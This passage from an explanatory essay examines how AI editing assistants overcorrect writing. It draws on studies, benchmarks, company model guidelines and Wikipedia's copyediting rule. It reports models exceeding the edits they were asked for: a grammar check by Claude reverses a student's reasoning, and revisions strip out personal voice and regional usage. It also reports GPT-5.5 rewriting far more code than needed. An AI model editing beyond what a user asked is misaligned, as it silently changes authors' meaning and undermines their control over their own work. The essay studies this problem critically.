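The changes in vocabulary also suggest that the models' "minimal" revisions were not minimal. On a scale where 0 means that two texts use the same words equally often, the students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When the models had the expert's feedback, their "minimal" revisions averaged between 0.57 and 0.62. Claude's general revisions scored 0.48, so they changed the vocabulary less than its "minimal" ones did.

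To measure changes in meaning, the researchers turned each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculated how far each revision moved it. With the grammar prompt and no expert feedback, the average shift was between 0.010 and 0.013 for the three models. With feedback, it roughly tripled, to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so some of the extra changes may have been attempts to follow it. On a second type of embedding, GPT-5 mini's essays moved only about a fifth as far with the grammar prompt as with the "minimal" prompt.

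A small average shift can still hide a serious error, because changing a few words can reverse a claim. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude, revising for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed "perhaps". It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, though the new reason supports the opposite. This reversal may barely change the text's embedding, since both versions discuss the same things in similar words.

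Claude also added that tension over the cars would last until production costs fell, which may have come from the expert's feedback. But a grammar check did not require the reversal. Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed a student's conclusion, but they support this with examples rather than a count. The evidence shows that a grammar check can change an author's argument, but not how often this happens.

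### Lost voice, and whether writers mind

One of the students joked that self-driving cars might sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. Gemini was asked to expand the essay, but it also removed detail by replacing the joke with a general reference to "futuristic fiction".

When asked for general revisions, the three models reduced pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. Fewer pronouns often means less first-person writing, and the researchers found that the models tended to replace personal experience with impersonal argument. These figures don't show what the models would do if asked only to proofread.

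Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly chose 45 people to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. They classed 28 of the 55 as light users, meaning they had generated less than 40% of their text with the model. Twelve of the 55 refused to let it generate any of the essay.

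Compared with people who wrote without AI, the 27 heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. Light users, who mostly asked for information or advice, gave ratings similar to those of people without AI.

The researchers also had GPT-4o judge each essay's position. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. The model may have weakened their opinions, but participants chose how much to rely on it. People who had no strong view on money and happiness, or who cared less about their voice, may have been more willing to let a model write the essay. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, because access was assigned at random.

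The satisfaction ratings suggest that some people will give up their voice for a finished essay. That is reasonable when the topic is assigned and the payment is eight dollars. But the ratings are weak evidence about a wedding speech or a letter to a friend, where much of the value comes from the writer's voice. A writer who is satisfied with a whole essay also may not have noticed and approved each change.

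Other evidence suggests that people like edits they didn't strictly need. Human judges in the grammar studies often preferred fluent rewrites, and professional translators accepted about half of an automatic editor's suggestions. But the judges were rating other people's sentences, and the 2021 students never saw the models' revisions of their essays, so nobody knows which changes they would have kept. A better test would have writers decide whether they want each edit to their own text, then decide again a week later.

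### Convergence on one style

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States completed writing tasks related to their own culture, with and without inline suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more Western in both subject matter and style. They also improved the Americans' efficiency more than the Indians'.

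The model suggested text while people were writing, so this experiment doesn't measure overcorrection. It is still relevant to editing because people's writing became more Western even though they could decide which suggestions to accept.

The student essays show a similar pattern. When students revised their own work, the embeddings moved in many different directions. Revisions by models from different companies mostly moved them in the same direction, towards a region that contained none of the human essays. Again, most of these prompts asked for substantial revision. A check limited to grammar moves an essay's embedding much less, so it can do less to make essays alike.

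Convergence fits poorly into the decision rule because h covers only the harm an edit does to the person whose work it changes. A thousand writers might each be happy with the same smoother phrase, but their readers would still lose variety.

Some people want their writing to become more like other people's, such as learners who want correct English. The harm is clearer when an edit replaces something that was already right. In Indian English, to "prepone" a meeting is to move it to an earlier time. When an Indian author uses the word in writing to Indian colleagues, there is no error to correct. If millions of people use a corrector that changes it anyway, the word may become rarer.

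### Damage over repeated edits

People often ask a model to edit the same document repeatedly. To measure how much of the document survives, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, used edits that can be reversed. In one task, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, the model then merges those files back into one file in date order. If both steps go well, the result has the same content as the original, so any difference in content is damage. The method needs no human-written answer, though it can't show which step caused the damage.

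The benchmark covers 52 fields, from accounting and recipes to fiction and computer code. A separate program for each field compares the content rather than the exact wording. The recipe program, for example, treats 200 grams of butter as the same as 0.2 kilograms but different from 800 grams. A model that ignored both requests would return a perfect copy, so the researchers also checked that models were attempting the edits.

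Each test consists of 10 of these round trips, or 20 edits, on a document of several thousand tokens. The table shows the average similarity to the original for the three best models, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Tests with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
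| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

On average, these three models lost about a quarter of the content, and all 19 models tested lost about half. In each of the three, more than 80% of the damage came from severe failures, defined as drops of at least 10 points in one round trip. Because the loss is mostly sudden, a user who finds the first few edits perfect has little assurance about later ones. The best models also tended to leave content in place but make it wrong, which is harder to notice than a missing paragraph.

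Models damaged longer documents more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Giving it tools to edit files and run code lowered its score in the main test from 71.5 to 68.3, though the researchers used only a basic set of tools. The exception to the damage was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly.

These figures don't measure the damage from proofreading, because the tasks required substantial restructuring. Laban and colleagues found that tasks such as splitting and merging caused more damage than local changes. Models are also improving quickly. By the researchers' count, OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o they tested 16 months before the version of GPT-5.4, and GPT-4o scored only 14.7 after 20 edits.

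Light corrections could still add up. The invented editor A from the first section alters 10% of correct sentences each time it checks a text. If each check were independent, five checks would alter 41% of them (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). Editor B, which alters 1%, would alter about 5%. The real total might be lower, since a model may leave a sentence alone once it has the model's preferred wording. An author can guard against accumulated changes by keeping the first draft and comparing the final version with it, because each round of changes looks small when compared only with the version before.

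### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and *Claude's new constitution* describes it as the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave. Other training and instructions are supposed to be consistent with it.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A person who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would be too liberal.

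This seems right, but the line between flow and content isn't always clear. In the Leeds example, adding "because" improves the flow but also adds the claim that one event caused the other. Under Anthropic's principle, Claude could join the two sentences with "and", which doesn't add that claim, or ask the author how the events were connected.

In the constitution's next example, a user asks Claude to fix one bug. The user presumably wants the whole program to work, so Anthropic wants Claude to mention any other bugs it finds, "but not necessarily fix" them. "Not necessarily" leaves room for judgment. Fixing a second bug may be sensible if it is on the same line and the user has asked for working code, but changing how the rest of the program handles errors probably isn't.

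Anthropic adds that users have the right to decide things within their own purview. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should attempt the fix the user wants. It should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and it shouldn't assume too much about what someone "really" wants. Anthropic also warns that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, so an assistant that refused to edit any essay would fail by this standard too.

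OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The first version, described in *Introducing the Model Spec*, told models to be "as helpful as possible without overstepping". The October version of *Model Spec* (2025) has stricter rules for assistants that carry out tasks. The assistant and the user must share an understanding of what the assistant may do, and the assistant must keep to it even if going further "seems to be in the user's best interest". If a broader task would give a much better result, the assistant should tell the user and ask for approval. Users and developers can't override these rules.

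A product's design can limit what the assistant edits. In one example, a user has turned on an option that applies code changes automatically and asks the assistant to fix a memory leak in an image function. The assistant edits that function directly and explains what it changed. By the same logic, someone who presses a button labelled "Fix spelling" has agreed only to spelling corrections.

OpenAI also wants models to minimise side effects and prefer changes that are easy to reverse. In its example, a user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted, and the assistant offers to archive them instead. The equivalent in editing is to keep the original and mark the changes. An assistant that edits the author's file directly, rather than returning a corrected copy in the chat, needs a way to undo the change.

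OpenAI has updated the Model Spec since then, most recently in August 2026. The *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes on teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's abilities, and some small edits, but mention no change to the rules on scope or side effects.

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly agree. Both want the model to follow the purpose of a request without expanding it, and to mention other problems it finds. Anthropic gives an example about an essay and relies more on judgment. OpenAI's firmest rules are for tasks such as booking travel, so applying them to a paragraph would take some interpretation. None of these passages specifies how confident a model should be before it changes something.

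The documents can guide training and help users know what to expect, but only measurements can show whether the models follow them. Both companies ask for restraint, yet GPT-5.5 rewrote far more code than necessary to fix one-line bugs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often edited code that was already fixed.

### Wikipedia's rule on copyediting

Wikipedia's volunteer editors adopted a policy on March 20, 2026, against using language models to generate or rewrite articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The policy's stated reason is that text from these models often violates Wikipedia's core content rules. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. The previous guideline had only prohibited using AI to write new articles from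 scratch.

The policy makes an exception for copyediting. Editors may use a model "to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). They may adopt some of the suggestions after human review, as long as the model adds no content. Adair's report, published four days earlier, quotes the word "refinements" where Boing Boing has "basic copyedits". Wikipedia's editors may have narrowed the wording in between, since a refinement could include a change of style.

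Limiting AI suggestions to an editor's "own writing" helps protect the intended meaning, because the person reviewing the suggestions knows what they meant and, ideally, what their source says. Someone polishing a stranger's paragraph may not notice that "may cause" has become "causes". On Wikipedia, that edit could leave a sentence with a citation that no longer supports it.

The rule also depends on the reviewer reading each suggestion carefully, which the policy can't guarantee. A change that alters a fact is easier to miss on a page full of harmless comma changes.

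### When to report a fault and leave it alone

Anthropic's advice to point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them can also guide prose editing. It works best when the assistant can see that something is wrong but can't tell what the author intended.

Suppose a wedding invitation gives the date as Saturday, June 12, 2026. That day is a Friday, so either the weekday or the date is wrong. The assistant can be certain there is a mistake, but if both explanations are equally likely, any correction has only a 50% chance of being right. The calculation in the first section used one probability for whether the text is wrong and whether the correction is right, but this case needs a separate probability for each.

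With the earlier values, where a needed edit has a benefit of 1, a wrong one does harm of 3 and reviewing an edit takes 0.2, changing the date has an expected value of

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 = −1.2

A flag takes 0.5 units of the author's effort and leads to the right correction, so it is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A wrong correction would also be worse than the original mistake, because guests might notice that the day and date don't match and ask, but they would have no reason to question a wrong date that matches its day.

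Flagging becomes a burden when an error and its correction are both obvious. Suppose an assistant finds 40 apparent typos in a long email and 39 of its corrections are right. The remaining one changes an unusual surname into a common word. The table compares three ways of handling the 40 corrections, using the same values and assuming that an author who sees a wrong change always catches it.

| What the assistant does | Benefit | Harm | Author's effort | Total |
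|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects everything without showing the changes | 39 | 3 | 0 | 36 |
| Corrects everything and shows each change | 39 | 0 | 8 | 31 |
| Flags each word and changes nothing | 39 | 0 | 20 | 19 |

A silent fix is best here. Most people who ask for help with typing errors want them fixed without discussion. But if getting the surname wrong does more than 8 units of harm, as it might in a eulogy, showing the changes is better.

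Of the 40, the assistant could correct the obvious errors, ask about the surname and let the author view every change on request. This would also reduce the risk, which OpenAI mentions in the Model Spec, that people who must confirm many trivial things will start confirming everything automatically.

Someone learning to write may want an assistant to point out more errors and silently fix fewer. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its constitution, where a user who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, unless they have said they want to improve. A student who asks for help with their written English might learn more from a marked error than from a clean copy. When the same student applies for a job the next day, they may just want the clean copy, so the assistant needs to know what the text is for as well as how well the person writes.

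Matters of style are different because there may be no fault to report. An assistant that flags every sentence fragment in a personal essay leaves the words alone but still tells the author that something is wrong with them. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the Indian participants' writing became more Western even though they were free to ignore the model's suggestions. An assistant asked only to check for errors should therefore usually say nothing about a fragment, a regional word or a joke that it would have phrased differently. If the author asks how the piece sounds, the assistant can give an opinion.
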